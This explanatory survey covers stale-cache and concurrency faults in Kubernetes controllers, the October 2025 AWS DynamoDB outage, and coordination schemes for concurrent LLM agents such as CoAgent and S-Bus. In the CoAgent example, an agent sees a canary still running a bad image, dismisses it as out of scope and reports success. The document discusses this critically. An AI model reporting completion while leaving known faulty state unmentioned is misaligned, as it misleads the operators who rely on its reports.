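Kubernetes is a widely used system for running software across a cluster of machines. A central data store records what should be running and what is running. Programs called controllers repeatedly compare the two and act on any difference, for example by starting a third copy of a web server when only two are running. To reduce load on the central store, controllers read cached copies of its records. Updates reach these copies after a delay, which the Kubernetes design document *KEP-5647* (2025) puts at milliseconds in good conditions and seconds or even minutes in bad ones.

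Sun, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Reliability Testing for Cluster Management Controllers*, built a tool called Sieve that tests controllers by disturbing what they read. Sieve first runs a controller normally and records every change to the cluster. It then repeats the run many times with a disturbance at a chosen point and compares the outcome with the normal run. It uses three kinds of disturbance:

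- **Stale state:** Sieve connects the controller to a server whose cached copy has fallen behind, so the controller reads an earlier state of the cluster as if it were the present one.
- **Unobserved state:** Sieve holds back notifications so that the controller misses a short-lived change. A controller for the database Cassandra deleted a server's storage only if it saw a brief notice that the server was about to go. When it missed the notice, the storage stayed behind, and new servers that tried to reuse it could not join the database.
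- **Interrupted intermediate state:** Sieve crashes the controller between two related updates. To enlarge a storage volume from 10 to 15 gigabytes, a controller for the message queue RabbitMQ first recorded 15 as the current size and then requested the extra space. After a crash between the two steps, the restarted controller found that the recorded size already matched the desired one, so it never made the request.

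A stale-state bug in a controller for the database MongoDB shows how much damage an old copy can do:

1. A user shuts down a database. Kubernetes marks its record for deletion, and the record carries the unique ID 1.
2. The controller reads the mark and correctly deletes the database's running programs and storage.
3. The user creates a new database with the same name. It gets the ID 2 and starts running.
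4. Sieve connects the controller to a server whose copy dates from step 1, so the controller reads the deletion mark again.
5. The controller deletes all the programs and storage under that name, which now belong to the new database.

The deletion mark was real, but it applied to a database that no longer existed. Sun and colleagues concluded that the controller should have compared IDs as well as names. They found that controllers generally made too little use of the unique IDs and version numbers that Kubernetes provides.

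Sieve found 46 new bugs in ten popular controllers, with at least two in each. By the time of publication, developers had confirmed 35 of them, fixed 22 and rejected none. Stale states caused 19 of the bugs, interrupted intermediate states 11 and unobserved states 7. The tests also exposed 9 bugs that none of these three disturbances had directly caused. The consequences included 12 cases of application outage and 8 of data loss.

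Searching the logs for errors revealed only 5 of the 46 bugs. Comparing the cluster's final state with that of the normal run revealed 28, and counting how often the controller had created and deleted each item revealed 17 more. In one of those 17, a controller working from stale data deleted the component that passes users' requests to a database, then recreated it once the data caught up. The final state was correct, but users had lost access to the database in the meantime.

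Random fault injection would almost always have missed some of these bugs. One appeared only if the controller crashed within a particular 0.7 milliseconds of a 440-second test, which a randomly timed crash would hit about once in 630,000 runs. Sieve hits that window reliably because it waits for a specific change in the cluster before triggering the crash. It also skips disturbances that cannot affect what the controller does. For the MongoDB controller, this and similar shortcuts cut more than 140,000 possible tests to 584.

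The split among the 46 bugs partly reflects what Sieve was built to provoke. By contrast, *Who Watches the Watchers?* (2026) analyzes 412 failures that occurred in real use in 13 Kubernetes operators, controllers that each manage a particular application. The largest group arose from the operators' interactions with the applications themselves, which earlier work had largely overlooked. A simple test of those interactions found 86 new bugs in six operators, and developers have confirmed 53 of them, according to the slides by Gu (2026). Stale caches have been shown to cause serious damage, but they are probably not the main reason operators fail.

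### A freshness check for controllers

In April 2026, Kubernetes (2026) added a freshness check to four of its built-in controllers and turned it on by default. Every change to the central store has a version number, and the controller now records the number of its latest write for each item it manages. Before acting on that item, it compares this number with the latest version in its cache. If the cache is older, the controller waits and tries again, waiting longer after each failed attempt. Without the check, a controller that had just started a third web server could read an old record showing two and start a fourth.

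The check guarantees only that a controller's cache includes the controller's own writes. If another program has changed the cluster since then, the cache can pass the check and still be out of date. The controller keeps the version numbers in memory, so a restart erases them, and the design document lists restarts as still needing work. The main risk it describes is that a controller pauses and never resumes, because an item that no controller is managing can do as much harm as a wrong action.

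For disruptive actions, the document proposes reading the live record first. Doing this for every action would overload the central store, which is why controllers have caches. Kubernetes' *KEP-2340* describes a method that puts less load on the store, in which the server fetches only the latest version number from the store, waits for its own cache to reach that version, and then answers from the cache. Both methods give the controller current information, but the record can still change before the controller acts.

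Testing is still necessary even when developers can prove a controller correct. Sun (2025) built the first Kubernetes controllers mathematically proven correct, but notes that most existing controllers have no verified replacement and that bugs can still arise where verified and unverified programs interact.

### How common timing faults are in operation

*What bugs cause production cloud incidents?*, by Liu, Lu and colleagues, gives a rough figure for how often timing bugs cause high-severity incidents in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The sample was all 112 such incidents caused by software bugs over six months in 2018, according to acolyer (2019), a blog that summarizes computing research. Timing bugs caused 13% of them, according to Mytton, or about 15 incidents. Software bugs caused around 40% of all high-severity incidents in that period, so timing bugs caused roughly one in 20.

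The share could be higher or lower elsewhere. Another 31% of the bug-related incidents came from poor detection or handling of failed components, and in some of these the system may have treated a healthy machine as failed after a timeout. The count also leaves out failures that nobody noticed or traced to their cause. It covers conventional programs, which usually act on their data much sooner than LLM agents do.

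Kubernetes now collects data that could give a more direct answer for its own controllers. Along with the freshness check, it added a counter for how many times each controller has skipped work because its cache was behind. Cluster operators can compare that count with the controller's total activity to see how often it would otherwise have acted on a cache that was missing its own last change.

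## The October 2025 Amazon outage: a freshness check that was itself out of date

On October 19, 2025, a program at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, checked that its instructions were current but then waited so long to carry them out that they became outdated. The mistake erased every address for one of Amazon's main databases and started an outage that lasted more than 14 hours. The outage affected services including Zoom, Venmo, Snapchat and Reddit. CU Boulder's *AWS down* (2025) cites Reuters as calling the outage the biggest internet disruption since the CrowdStrike failure a year earlier.

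The programs involved were conventional automation with fixed rules, not LLM agents. The main account is AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)*. Craig Howard of the DynamoDB team added detail in a conference talk later that year. Kazuya published an automatic transcript of the talk in *AWS re:Invent 2025*.

### How Amazon updates DynamoDB's addresses

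The domain name system (DNS) translates names into the numerical addresses of machines. DynamoDB is a database that many customers and many of Amazon's own services rely on. In each region, its name points to hundreds of load balancers, which pass requests to servers. The correct list of addresses keeps changing as Amazon adds capacity and routes traffic away from faults.

A program called the Planner monitors the load balancers and regularly writes a plan, a file that lists which ones to use and how much traffic each should get. Three programs called Enactors, each in a separate group of data centers, pick up the latest plan and enter it in Route 53, Amazon's DNS service. One Enactor could do the work, but Amazon runs three in case one fails. The Enactors do not communicate with each other.

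To apply a plan, an Enactor creates a complete new set of DNS records and then switches a pointer from the old set to the new one. Older sets stay in place for a while so that an operator can switch the pointer back to one of them. After applying a plan, an Enactor deletes sets much older than its own to avoid running out of records.

DynamoDB has several names, called endpoints, each with its own pointer and lock. An Enactor takes a lock by writing its identity and an expiry time into a DNS text record. If another Enactor already has the lock, the first one waits and tries again. Other Amazon services keep such locks in DynamoDB, but the Enactors don't, because they have to work even when DynamoDB is down.

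### An old plan replaces a new one

Before applying a plan, an Enactor checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied. In the table, Enactor A makes this check and then falls behind. The plan numbers are invented; 110 and 145 come from Howard's talk.

| Enactor A | Enactor B | Plan in use |
|---|---|---|
| Checks that plan 110 is newer than plan 109 | | 109 |
| Tries repeatedly to get the lock | Applies plan 145 after many newer plans have come out | 145 |
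| | Starts deleting plans much older than 145 | 145 |
| Gets the lock and switches the pointer to plan 110 | | 110 |
| | Deletes plan 110 | None |

At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, programs that looked up DynamoDB's main domain name in Northern Virginia began receiving a valid reply with no addresses and no error message.

Amazon's summary attributed Enactor A's lateness to "unusually high delays", and Gergely asked in *What caused the large AWS outage?* what had caused them. Howard later explained that the Enactor had failed to get the lock several times in a row and had waited after each failure. The team had expected such failures to be spread evenly among the Enactors. But if two Enactors compete and each wins half the time, a given Enactor will lose all ten attempts in about one of every 1,000 sets of ten. If its waits start at one second and double each time, those ten losses put it about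 17 minutes behind. The real odds and waits may have been different, but automation that runs day and night in every region will eventually produce a long run of failures.

Enactor A kept retrying the write without repeating the check. The lock could not stop A from applying an outdated plan, because it only kept two Enactors from changing the same endpoint at once, and A held the lock when it switched the pointer. Howard said the design allowed for an Enactor briefly restoring a slightly older plan, since the next update would correct it. The team had not considered that an Enactor might restore a plan old enough for the clean-up to delete.

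Most of the new plans that made plan 110 look so old were not urgent. They came from added capacity and routine traffic shifts, which could have taken hours. According to Howard, the fault would never have appeared if the Planner had produced fewer plans.

Two engineers reproduced the race by running model checkers on simplified versions of the system. Younas (2025), in *Reproducing the AWS Outage Race Condition with a Model Checker*, needed only two Enactors and four plans. The faster Enactor applied plan 4 and began its clean-up, the slower one then applied plan 3, and the clean-up deleted plan 3. Demirbas (2025), in *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition*, found no fault when an Enactor received a plan, applied it and cleaned up in one indivisible step. The fault appeared when these were three separate steps. Both models are based on Amazon's published description, so they show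 that the described sequence is possible but cannot reveal anything Amazon left out.

### Why the system could not repair itself

The Planner was still producing plans, and applying the next one should have quickly restored the addresses. A safeguard for undoing bad plans prevented this. Whenever an Enactor switched the main pointer to a new plan, it also set a rollback pointer to the previous plan, and neither change took effect unless both succeeded. The clean-up had deleted the plan in use, and the code could not handle a rollback pointer with nothing to point to, so every update failed. Having three Enactors did not help, because they all ran the same code on the same damaged records.

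Surfing Complexity's *AWS re:Invent talk on their Oct 25 incident* (2025) points out that Amazon had added every mechanism involved in the outage to improve reliability: the spare Enactors, the locks, the clean-up, the all-or-nothing updates and the rollback pointer. Each was a sensible precaution against a particular failure, but their interaction caused the harm.

Unlike FirstEnergy's operators in 2003, who had no alarms, Howard's team had hundreds. The team took 15 minutes to find the one that pointed directly to the cause. The plans also had long random identifiers instead of numbers, which made them hard for tired engineers to work with because the identifiers didn't show which plan was older.

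The engineers identified the DNS fault at 12:38 a.m., 50 minutes after it began. Many of their repair tools relied on a working Enactor, so they fixed some of those tools before restoring the records by hand at 2:25 a.m. Some customers still could not connect for up to 15 minutes afterward, because DNS servers elsewhere had stored the empty reply and kept returning it until it expired.

### What a conditional write would have prevented

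A conditional write would have stopped Enactor A from switching the pointer. Suppose the plan number serves as the pointer's version number. A would then have asked Route 53 to replace plan 109 with plan 110 only if the pointer was still at 109. The pointer was at 145, so Route 53 would have rejected the request. A would then have reread the pointer, found that its own plan was older, and dropped it. Dropping the plan would have done almost no harm, since the other Enactors had already done the same job with a newer one.

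Route 53 could already reject an update if the record had changed since it was read. According to AWS's *ChangeResourceRecordSets*, a request to delete a record must state the record's exact values, and a batch of changes takes effect completely or not at all. An Enactor could therefore send one batch that deletes the pointer to plan 109 and creates one to plan 110. If the pointer had changed in the meantime, the deletion would fail and neither change would take effect.

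Amazon's locks used the same technique. Every batch began by deleting and recreating the Enactor's lock record, so the batch failed if another Enactor had taken the lock. Enactor A could therefore write only while it held the lock, but the write did not depend on which plan it replaced.

If an Enactor only replaces a plan with a newer one, and makes each replacement conditional in this way, the number of the plan in use can only rise. Once the pointer has reached 145, it can never return to 110. The clean-up that follows plan 145 deletes only plans well below 145, so it can never delete the one in use.

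Deliberate rollbacks are an exception, because an operator who switches back to plan 110 lowers the number again, and a later clean-up could delete the plan while customers are using it. Amazon could avoid this by reissuing the old plan's contents under a new number, such as 147. It could also make each deletion conditional on the plan not being in use.

A second ordinary check just before the write would probably have been enough that night, because Enactor A was so far behind. It would still have left a small gap between the check and the write. A program can pause during that gap, as Kleppmann (2016) notes in an article on locks shared between machines, and the write itself can arrive late, as in a GitHub incident where the network delayed packets by about 90 seconds.

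Kleppmann's remedy is to give each new holder of a lock a higher number and have the store reject any write numbered lower than one it has already accepted. If a program with lock number 33 pauses, and another takes the lock with number 34 and writes, the first program's late write fails. This would not have stopped Enactor A, which had just obtained the lock and would have had the highest number. The number needs to show the age of the plan, since a program can get a new lock while holding old information.

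### Leases that expired faster than Amazon could renew them

Restoring the addresses fixed DynamoDB, but the outage continued. Amazon's EC2 service rents out virtual machines that run on physical servers. A management program holds a lease on each server, meaning a claim that expires unless renewed. To renew it, the program must check the server's state every few minutes, and that check depends on DynamoDB.

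While DynamoDB was unreachable, the checks failed and the leases gradually expired. Virtual machines already running kept working, but EC2 would not start new ones on a server without a lease. Customers who asked for a new machine got an "insufficient capacity" error, even when healthy servers had room.

When DynamoDB came back at 2:25 a.m., the management programs tried to set up new leases across the whole region. There were so many servers that the attempts timed out before they could finish, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. AWS calls this congestive collapse, a state in which a system is fully busy but makes no progress.

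An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a program can set up 100 leases a second and each attempt expires after five minutes, so at most 30,000 attempts can finish in time. If 90,000 servers need leases at once, the other 60,000 attempts expire in the queue, and 60,000 new attempts join behind them. If the program works through the expired attempts first, which takes ten minutes, the new ones expire too. Adding retries only makes the queue longer. If an operator empties the queue and admits 30,000 servers at a time, the program can finish the remaining 60,000 in ten minutes.

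Amazon's engineers did much the same. They had no established procedure for this situation and tried several other measures first. At 4:14 a.m. they limited incoming work and began restarting selected management machines, which emptied their queues. Every server had a lease again by 5:28 a.m., three hours after the fault that had caused the leases to expire was fixed. A program that discarded expired requests before working on them would have wasted less effort, though it might still have needed a limit on new requests.

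Expired credentials caused a longer delay in Redshift, Amazon's data analysis service. When machines in a Redshift cluster could not refresh their credentials, the automation started to replace those machines. EC2 could not yet supply the new virtual machines this required, so the affected clusters were unavailable in the meantime. Amazon restored the last affected cluster at 4:05 a.m. on October 21, more than 25 hours after it had repaired DynamoDB's addresses.

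### Healthy machines removed and restored

A new virtual machine cannot communicate until it receives its network settings. A backlog of undelivered settings had built up during the lease failure, and by 6:21 a.m. the system that distributes them was running late. EC2 could start new machines again, but some of them had no working connection.

The late settings caused false failures in the health checks of Amazon's Network Load Balancer, which customers and other Amazon services use to distribute traffic. Its checking system regularly tests each machine and removes from DNS any that fail. The system was putting new machines into service before their settings had fully arrived, so some healthy machines failed their tests. When a later test succeeded, the system put them back. Engineers call this repeated switching "flapping".

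Flapping also created more work for the checking system, slowing it down and delaying its tests. The delays triggered an automatic failover that took whole groups of load-balancing machines out of service. Some applications then had too few machines left to handle their traffic. From 7:04 a.m., failed health checks also caused machines used by Lambda, Amazon's service for running short programs, to be shut down while EC2 still could not reliably replace them.

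Like a timeout, a failed health check is ambiguous, because the machine may be broken or may just not have received its settings yet. Removing one healthy machine does little harm, but removing many at once can cause the overload that the checks are meant to prevent, so the safest response depends on how many machines appear to have failed. AWS's *Update the target group health settings for your Network Load Balancer* describes a safeguard based on this number. By default, a load balancer with too few healthy machines sends traffic to all of them.

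Amazon's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m. At 9:36 a.m., engineers switched off the automatic failover, which brought the healthy machines back into service. Network settings were arriving at normal speed by 10:36 a.m. The engineers switched the failover back on at 2:09 p.m., after EC2 recovered.

### The fixes and how Amazon tested them

Amazon switched off the Planner and the Enactors in every region, because the same race could have happened anywhere. Howard said this was complete by 5:38 a.m. on October 20. DynamoDB could keep running on the last plan in each region because Amazon installs capacity well ahead of demand, so for a few days an aging plan was safer than automation that might delete the current one.

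In its summary, Amazon promised to fix the race condition and add protections against incorrect plans before turning the automation back on. InfoQ's *Race Condition in DynamoDB DNS System* (2025) still described the fix as pending in November, but according to Howard, Amazon had it ready and validated by October 22. The fix reached the first region on October 24, and by October 28 it was in all regions and the automation was running again.

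Ordinary tests would rarely produce the order of events that caused the outage, so the team validated the fix by checking the possible states of a mathematical model of the system. The original design was correct, but small changes to the code over the years had introduced the race condition. A model built at the design stage would have missed the fault unless engineers had kept comparing it with the code.

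The team used Amazon Q, an LLM-based assistant, to help build the model, compare it with the code and search the logs. The assistant identified a failure at 11:49 p.m. as the first anomaly. The deletion had happened a minute earlier, so this failure was an effect of the fault, but finding it narrowed the search enough for the engineers to reconstruct the sequence.

To address failures in the later stages of the outage, AWS said it would limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove during a failover and add tests of how EC2 recovers its leases. It also said the systems that distribute data within EC2 would slow incoming work based on queue length. Howard's talk covered only DynamoDB and gave no completion dates for these changes.

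## Two AI agents repairing one computing cluster

The programs behind the Amazon outage followed fixed rules, so engineers could remove the fault by changing the rules. LLM agents can produce a similar fault even when each one does its task correctly. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements from a run with such a fault on a live Kubernetes cluster.

Agent A's job came from AIOpsLab, Microsoft Research's collection of cluster-repair exercises. A faulty update had left some deployments running a bad image. An image is a packaged program, and a deployment is the cluster's record of which image to run and in how many copies. Agent A had to find every affected deployment and restore the right image. Agent B had to prepare a trial release, or canary, of a service called geo by looking up geo's current image and creating a second deployment, geo-canary, with the same image.

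| Time (seconds) | Action | State of the cluster afterward | What is now out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 4.5 | A lists the deployments and finds three to repair, including geo | Three deployments have the bad image | Nothing |
| 4.5 | B reads geo's image | No change | Nothing |
| 6.1 | B creates geo-canary with the image it read | Four deployments have the bad image | A's list, which lacks geo-canary |
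| 8.2 | A repairs the three deployments on its list | Only geo-canary has the bad image | B's copy of geo's image |

Both agents reported success. The canary had no running copies yet, so nothing crashed and no alarm went off. The bad image would have started receiving users' requests at the next release.

If the agents had worked one after the other, in either order, geo-canary would have ended up with the good image. If agent A had finished before agent B started, B would have copied the repaired image. If B had gone first, A's list would have included geo-canary as a fourth deployment to repair.

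Lyu and colleagues argue that a stronger model would have acted the same way, because every step was correct when the agent took it. That is true of the steps in the table, but less convincing for what followed. Agent A's closing check listed the new canary, and A decided it was outside the incident. A more cautious agent could have inspected the canary or escalated the question to a person.

### Why dividing up the writes did not help

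A common way to keep agents from interfering with each other is to give each one its own files to change. Claude Code, for example, prompts teams of agents to work on separate sets of files. Agents A and B already met this condition, since A changed only existing deployments and B only created a new one.

The fault was in what the agents read, because B's write depended on an image that A was about to replace. The final state broke a rule that covered both agents' work, namely that the canary must match geo. Dividing up the work would prevent this only if it also stopped each agent from reading anything another might change. That is rarely practical, because agents search entire code repositories and list entire clusters to find out what their task involves.

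Another approach gives each agent a private copy of the shared state and merges the copies at the end. The version-control program Git can merge files this way, but it only detects conflicts between edits that overlap in the text. If A's repair and B's canary were edits to files in a repository, Git would merge them without reporting a conflict. A second LLM could review the merged result, but it would often lack the reasons behind each agent's changes. Live clusters and production databases usually can't be copied and merged at all.

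### Serializability

Database researchers call a run serializable if its outcome matches that of running the same tasks one after another in some order. For agents, Lyu and colleagues require that each one work from the values it would have read at its place in that order, and that the shared state end up as that order would have left it. Any order is acceptable, so serializability does not determine which agent should go first. It also does not correct bad plans, so two agents with contradictory instructions can still undo each other's work when they take turns.

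A program can check for serializability by working out which agent must come first in each conflict. A listed the deployments before B added one, so A must come before B. But B read geo's image before A changed it, so B must also come before A. These two requirements form a loop, so no order satisfies both. The same check works for any number of agents, and a run without loops is always serializable.

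### Locking and optimistic control

Databases have two standard ways to prevent such loops. One is two-phase locking, in which an agent takes a shared lock on everything it reads, which lets others read it but not change it. The agent takes an exclusive lock on everything it changes, which stops others from reading or changing it. It holds all its locks until it finishes the task.

Lyu and colleagues repeated the canary task with locks. Both agents read widely at the start and so held many shared locks. A then needed to change geo, which B had locked, and B needed to add a deployment to the list that A had locked. Each waited for the other until the system broke the deadlock by canceling B, which lost all its work and had to wait for A to finish before starting again. The run gave the right result in 53.1 seconds, compared with 50.2 seconds when the agents took turns.

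Optimistic control lets all agents work freely and checks for conflicts at the end. If anything an agent read has since changed, the agent discards its work and starts over. A conditional write applies the same idea to a single record. In the canary task, B had begun by surveying the whole cluster, so each of A's three repairs counted as a conflict. B could not tell from the failed validation which part of its work was outdated, so it discarded about 32 seconds of work and rebuilt everything. This run was also correct but took 63.7 seconds.

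Waiting or starting over wastes little time when a transaction lasts milliseconds, but an agent's task can last minutes or hours. Reading many items also makes conflicts more likely, even when the agent's work depends on only a few of those items.

Optimistic control and locking are also hard to use when agents act directly on a cluster. Optimistic control normally keeps an agent's writes in a private buffer until they pass validation, but an agent repairing a cluster has to apply a change and see what happens before choosing the next step. Locking lets writes take effect immediately, but breaking a deadlock then requires reversing whatever the canceled agent has done. A cluster has no general command for this, unlike a database, which can reverse its own writes.

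### How CoAgent coordinates the agents

CoAgent is a layer of software between the agents and the systems they change. It makes no agent wait for a lock and discards no agent's whole task. Instead, it relies on the agents' ability to understand a change and repair their own work:

1. At launch, CoAgent puts the agents in a fixed order. Suppose A comes before B.
2. Every tool declares which items it reads and writes, so CoAgent knows what each agent has read.
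3. When an agent reads something, CoAgent shows it the changes made by agents earlier in the order and hides those made by later ones.
4. Writes take effect on the live system immediately.
5. If a write changes something that a later agent has already read, CoAgent adds a notice with the new value to that agent's context before its next step.
6. The notified agent decides whether the change affects its work. If so, it repairs only the parts that depended on the old value.
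7. If two writes happened in the wrong order, CoAgent reverses and reapplies them itself, without asking a model.
8. An agent's work becomes final only after it has dealt with all its notices.

In the canary task, A's scan correctly omitted geo-canary because A came first in the order, and only B had outdated information. When A repaired geo, B received a notice, reread the image and changed that one setting on the canary. The repair was complete 6.4 seconds after A's write, and the whole run took 32.8 seconds. Without coordination, the agents had taken 31.8 seconds and left the canary on the bad image.

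Notices go only from earlier agents to later ones, because two-way notices could make the agents revise their changes forever. Suppose x and y are both 16. A has to set x to half of y, and B has to set y to half of x. Both read 16 and write 8. If each then gets a notice of the other's change, both write 4, then 2, and so on. If only B, the later agent, gets a notice, it changes y to 4 and stops. The result, x = 8 and y = 4, is the same as if A had finished before B started.

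A notice does not interrupt an agent in the middle of a reasoning step, so B may still act once on the old value. CoAgent therefore depends on being able to correct mistakes afterward. It also detects only changes made through its own tools, so if a person edits the cluster directly, no agent gets a notice.

### Undo actions

An action often destroys the information needed to work out how to undo it. For example, an agent can't rebuild a deleted database from the command that deleted it. Every CoAgent tool that changes something therefore has three parts. One saves whatever is needed to reverse the change, such as a full copy of the database, another makes the change, and the third can restore the earlier state. CoAgent keeps the saved information until the agent's task is final.

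CoAgent can handle some late writes without undoing another write. Suppose agent B, which comes after agent A in the order, has already set a limit to 5 when A sets it to 3. If the agents had taken turns, the limit would have ended at 5, so CoAgent records A's write without applying it. But if B has added a line to a file that A now has to extend, the position of B's line may depend on A's. CoAgent then removes B's line, applies A's write, and puts B's line back.

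Some actions, such as sending an email or making a payment, cannot be undone. CoAgent makes an agent wait until every earlier agent has finished before taking such an action. By then, no earlier agent can change the information the action is based on, but the agents lose the benefit of working in parallel.

*Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) notes that an undo action, even one prepared in advance, is a separate operation that can fail for its own reasons and may not reverse every outside consequence. For instance, restoring an old image does not recall the faulty replies that users received in the meantime. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes that outside services handle part of the reversal. A service would accept an identifier for the agent's whole task, pass it on to any other service it called, and be able to reverse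 everything done under that identifier. Because agents' tasks can last for hours, the services would also need a rule for how long to keep changes reversible.

CoAgent's approach also needs a suitable tool for every action, but many agents type commands into a shell instead. Lyu and colleagues added a tool-building agent that may inspect the cluster but not change it. When a working agent lacks a tool, the builder writes one, declares what the tool reads and writes, and adds an undo action. Starting with no tools, it built 25 over 71 AIOpsLab tasks, and all 12 that changed the cluster had a working undo action. Agents with these tools completed 63 tasks, while agents using the shell completed 45. The gain had little to do with concurrency, and Lyu and colleagues attribute it to the growing list of tools, which worked as a checklist of things to examine.

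### Results on ten conflicting workloads

Yang and colleagues made the general case for coordinating agents this way in a position paper, but discussed the trade-off between correctness, speed and inference cost only qualitatively. Lyu and colleagues measured it on ten pairs of tasks. They took five tasks from AIOpsLab and five from WorkBench, a simulated office with email, calendars and customer records, and wrote a conflicting task for each. They ran every method ten times on each pair. The table gives speed and token use (tokens are the units of text that models process and providers bill for) relative to running the two agents one after the other.

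| Method | Correct results | Speed | Tokens | Deadlocks or restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One after the other | Reference | 1 | 1 | None |
| No coordination | 13% | About 1.5 | About 1 | None |
| Locking | Far more than with no coordination | 1.04 | Substantially more than 1 | 0.81 deadlocks per run |
| Optimistic control | Far more than with no coordination | 0.93 | 1.83 | 0.95 restarts per run |
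| CoAgent | About 5 percentage points below the reference | 1.4 | 1.15 | No deadlocks |

Locking eliminated nearly all the time saved by parallel work, and optimistic control was slower than having the agents take turns. On its worst pair, optimistic control used 2.33 times as many tokens. CoAgent kept most of the speedup with a small overhead.

These figures come from pairs of tasks that Lyu and colleagues designed to collide. Most pairs of real tasks probably collide less often, which would reduce the overhead of both older methods and leave CoAgent less room to improve on them. Each test also used only two agents. In a larger group, each agent would have more notices to read and more chances to misjudge one.

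### When the notified agent misjudges a change

Lyu and colleagues proved that CoAgent's runs are serializable, but the proof assumes that a notified agent always recognizes whether a change matters and repairs exactly the affected work. In five of the 100 runs, the agent received the notice but misjudged its relevance. The runs used DeepSeek V4 Flash, a low-cost model. Lyu and colleagues expect stronger models to do better but leave that test to future work.

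A sample of 100 runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 11%. Small error rates also add up over a long task. If an agent receives ten important notices and has an independent 5% chance of misjudging each, it has a 40% chance of misjudging at least one. An agent that wrongly dismisses a notice carries on as if nothing had happened, so the result can be a silent failure like the original one.

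A database can make some of these judgments instead. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compares two checks that run when an agent writes to the database. Suppose an agent wants to promote a data snapshot that has passed validation. Before it does, another program may add a harmless audit note to the snapshot's record or mark the validation as failed. A version check rejects the promotion in both cases because the record has changed. A condition check tests whether the snapshot is still valid, so it rejects the promotion only if the validation has been marked as failed.

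In tests on PostgreSQL, the version check blocked 80% of actions when a harmless change had occurred first, while the condition check blocked none. Both blocked every unsafe write that violated a listed condition. But Zheng and colleagues also tested five hazards that the conditions did not cover, and the condition check missed all five. A condition check is therefore reliable only if its conditions cover everything that could make the action unsafe. A model can in principle detect an unlisted problem, though it may also miss one that a simple check would have caught.

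### Recording what agents read

All these methods depend on knowing what an agent read, and asking the agent is unreliable. Zheng and colleagues had models state the version number of the record they had been shown. One small model, Phi-4-mini, gave a different number in 43.7% of its proposals. Sometimes the wrong number matched the record's new version, so the check passed and an outdated action went through. Across three models, version checks allowed unsafe writes in 4.9% of cases when they relied on the model's number, and in none when the surrounding software kept the number.

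In *S-Bus*, Khan (2026) measured the same weakness for entire lists of records. Agents running on GPT-4o-mini listed the records they had used at each step, and judges reviewed a sample of 400 possible uses. LLM judges found that 32% of the claimed uses had not taken place, while a human annotator put the figure at 49%. The annotator and the main LLM judge agreed on nearly all clear cases, so the gap comes mostly from borderline ones. A checker that relied on such lists would reject sound work because of changes to records the agent never used.

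S-Bus is a server that holds the agents' shared records and keeps its own log of which version of each record it sends to which agent. When an agent submits work, S-Bus checks whether any other record the agent fetched has since changed. Khan gives the example of four agents fixing a bug in the web framework Django. Two of them read that the project uses the PostgreSQL database, and a third then switches it to SQLite for testing. The first two submit a migration script and a set of tests for the wrong database. Checking only the files they write would not catch this, because no other agent has changed those files. S-Bus rejects both submissions, and the agents reread the database description and redo their work.

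The log also has gaps. At each step, agents fetched only 26.1% of the records they referred to and took the rest from earlier text in their context. S-Bus covers many of these gaps because it keeps track of what it sent earlier in the session, so it still checks a record that an agent fetched at step 5 and used at step 12. It cannot log what an agent learned elsewhere, for example from another agent's message.

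In 80 trials, four agents designed different parts of a data pipeline and read one another's plans. With the check off, 590 of 639 submissions relied on at least one outdated plan. When the check was on, S-Bus rejected every such submission until the agent had read the current plans, with about 15 rejections per trial. Khan attributes the very high rate of stale submissions to the test having four agents that kept changing plans they all read.

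Khan did not measure whether the outdated plans made the finished pipelines worse, and two other experiments give reason to doubt that they did. In 600 trials where each agent wrote its own part of a program, an LLM judge rated all the results coherent, with or without the check. In another 180 trials, where all four agents wrote to a single record, the judge found contradictions in every result with the check on and in 85.6% with it off. The retries had let more of the agents add their conflicting contributions. S-Bus prevents submissions based on outdated records, but someone still has to resolve disagreements between agents.

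### Four anomalies with verified detectors

Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, defines four faults precisely enough for a program to find them in a log:

- Stale generation is the familiar case in which an agent commits work based on a value that another agent changed while the first was reasoning. For example, an agent books a flight for June 14 after the user has moved the trip to June 21.
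- A phantom tool is one that an agent plans to use but that somebody removes before the agent calls it.
- A causal cascade begins when an agent builds on a colleague's work and the colleague's work is later withdrawn. The dependent work remains in place although its basis is gone.
- Tool-effect reordering occurs when an agent issues several actions in one order and they take effect in another.

Khan wrote a detector for each type of fault and used Verus, a tool that checks proofs about software, to prove that the detectors flag exactly the logs that meet their formal definitions. The detector for causal cascades uses a broader definition because ordinary logs often don't record which work was withdrawn. It flags any value that can't be traced to a surviving write, including harmless values that were there from the start. The proofs can't establish that a flagged fault did any damage.

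Tool-effect reordering can occur in LangGraph, a widely used framework for building agents, because its standard component runs tool calls concurrently when a model requests several at once. Khan gave models a task with five dependent steps, from creating a database to sending it live traffic. GPT-4o-mini requested several steps at once in all 30 runs, and the effects happened out of order in 22 of them. In some runs, live traffic went to a database that did not exist yet. Claude Haiku 4.5 requested one step at a time and never triggered the fault.

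The tools and their delays were simulated, so the 22 out of 30 figure does not estimate how often this happens in real use. The component and the models' requests were real, however. LangGraph lists the results in the order the model requested them, so anyone investigating such a failure would see a transcript that looks correct even when the effects happened in the wrong order. Running the calls one at a time removed the fault.

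### How often agents collide

Khan also ran the stale-generation detector on the failure records behind the 36.9% figure for "inter-agent misalignment", which Yang and colleagues interpret as largely a concurrency problem. Khan could convert 600 of the 1,242 records to a suitable format, and the detector found no stale generations in them. Few of those 600 had agents reading and changing the same data. The scan covered only one kind of fault, and the unconverted records may differ, but it is the most direct evidence so far that stale reads explain little of the 36.9%.

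Khan ran six common agent designs 100 times each. Stale generation occurred only in the one design whose agents shared changeable data. In that design, a planner, an executor and a monitor used a common workspace, and the detector found stale generation in 90 of 100 runs.

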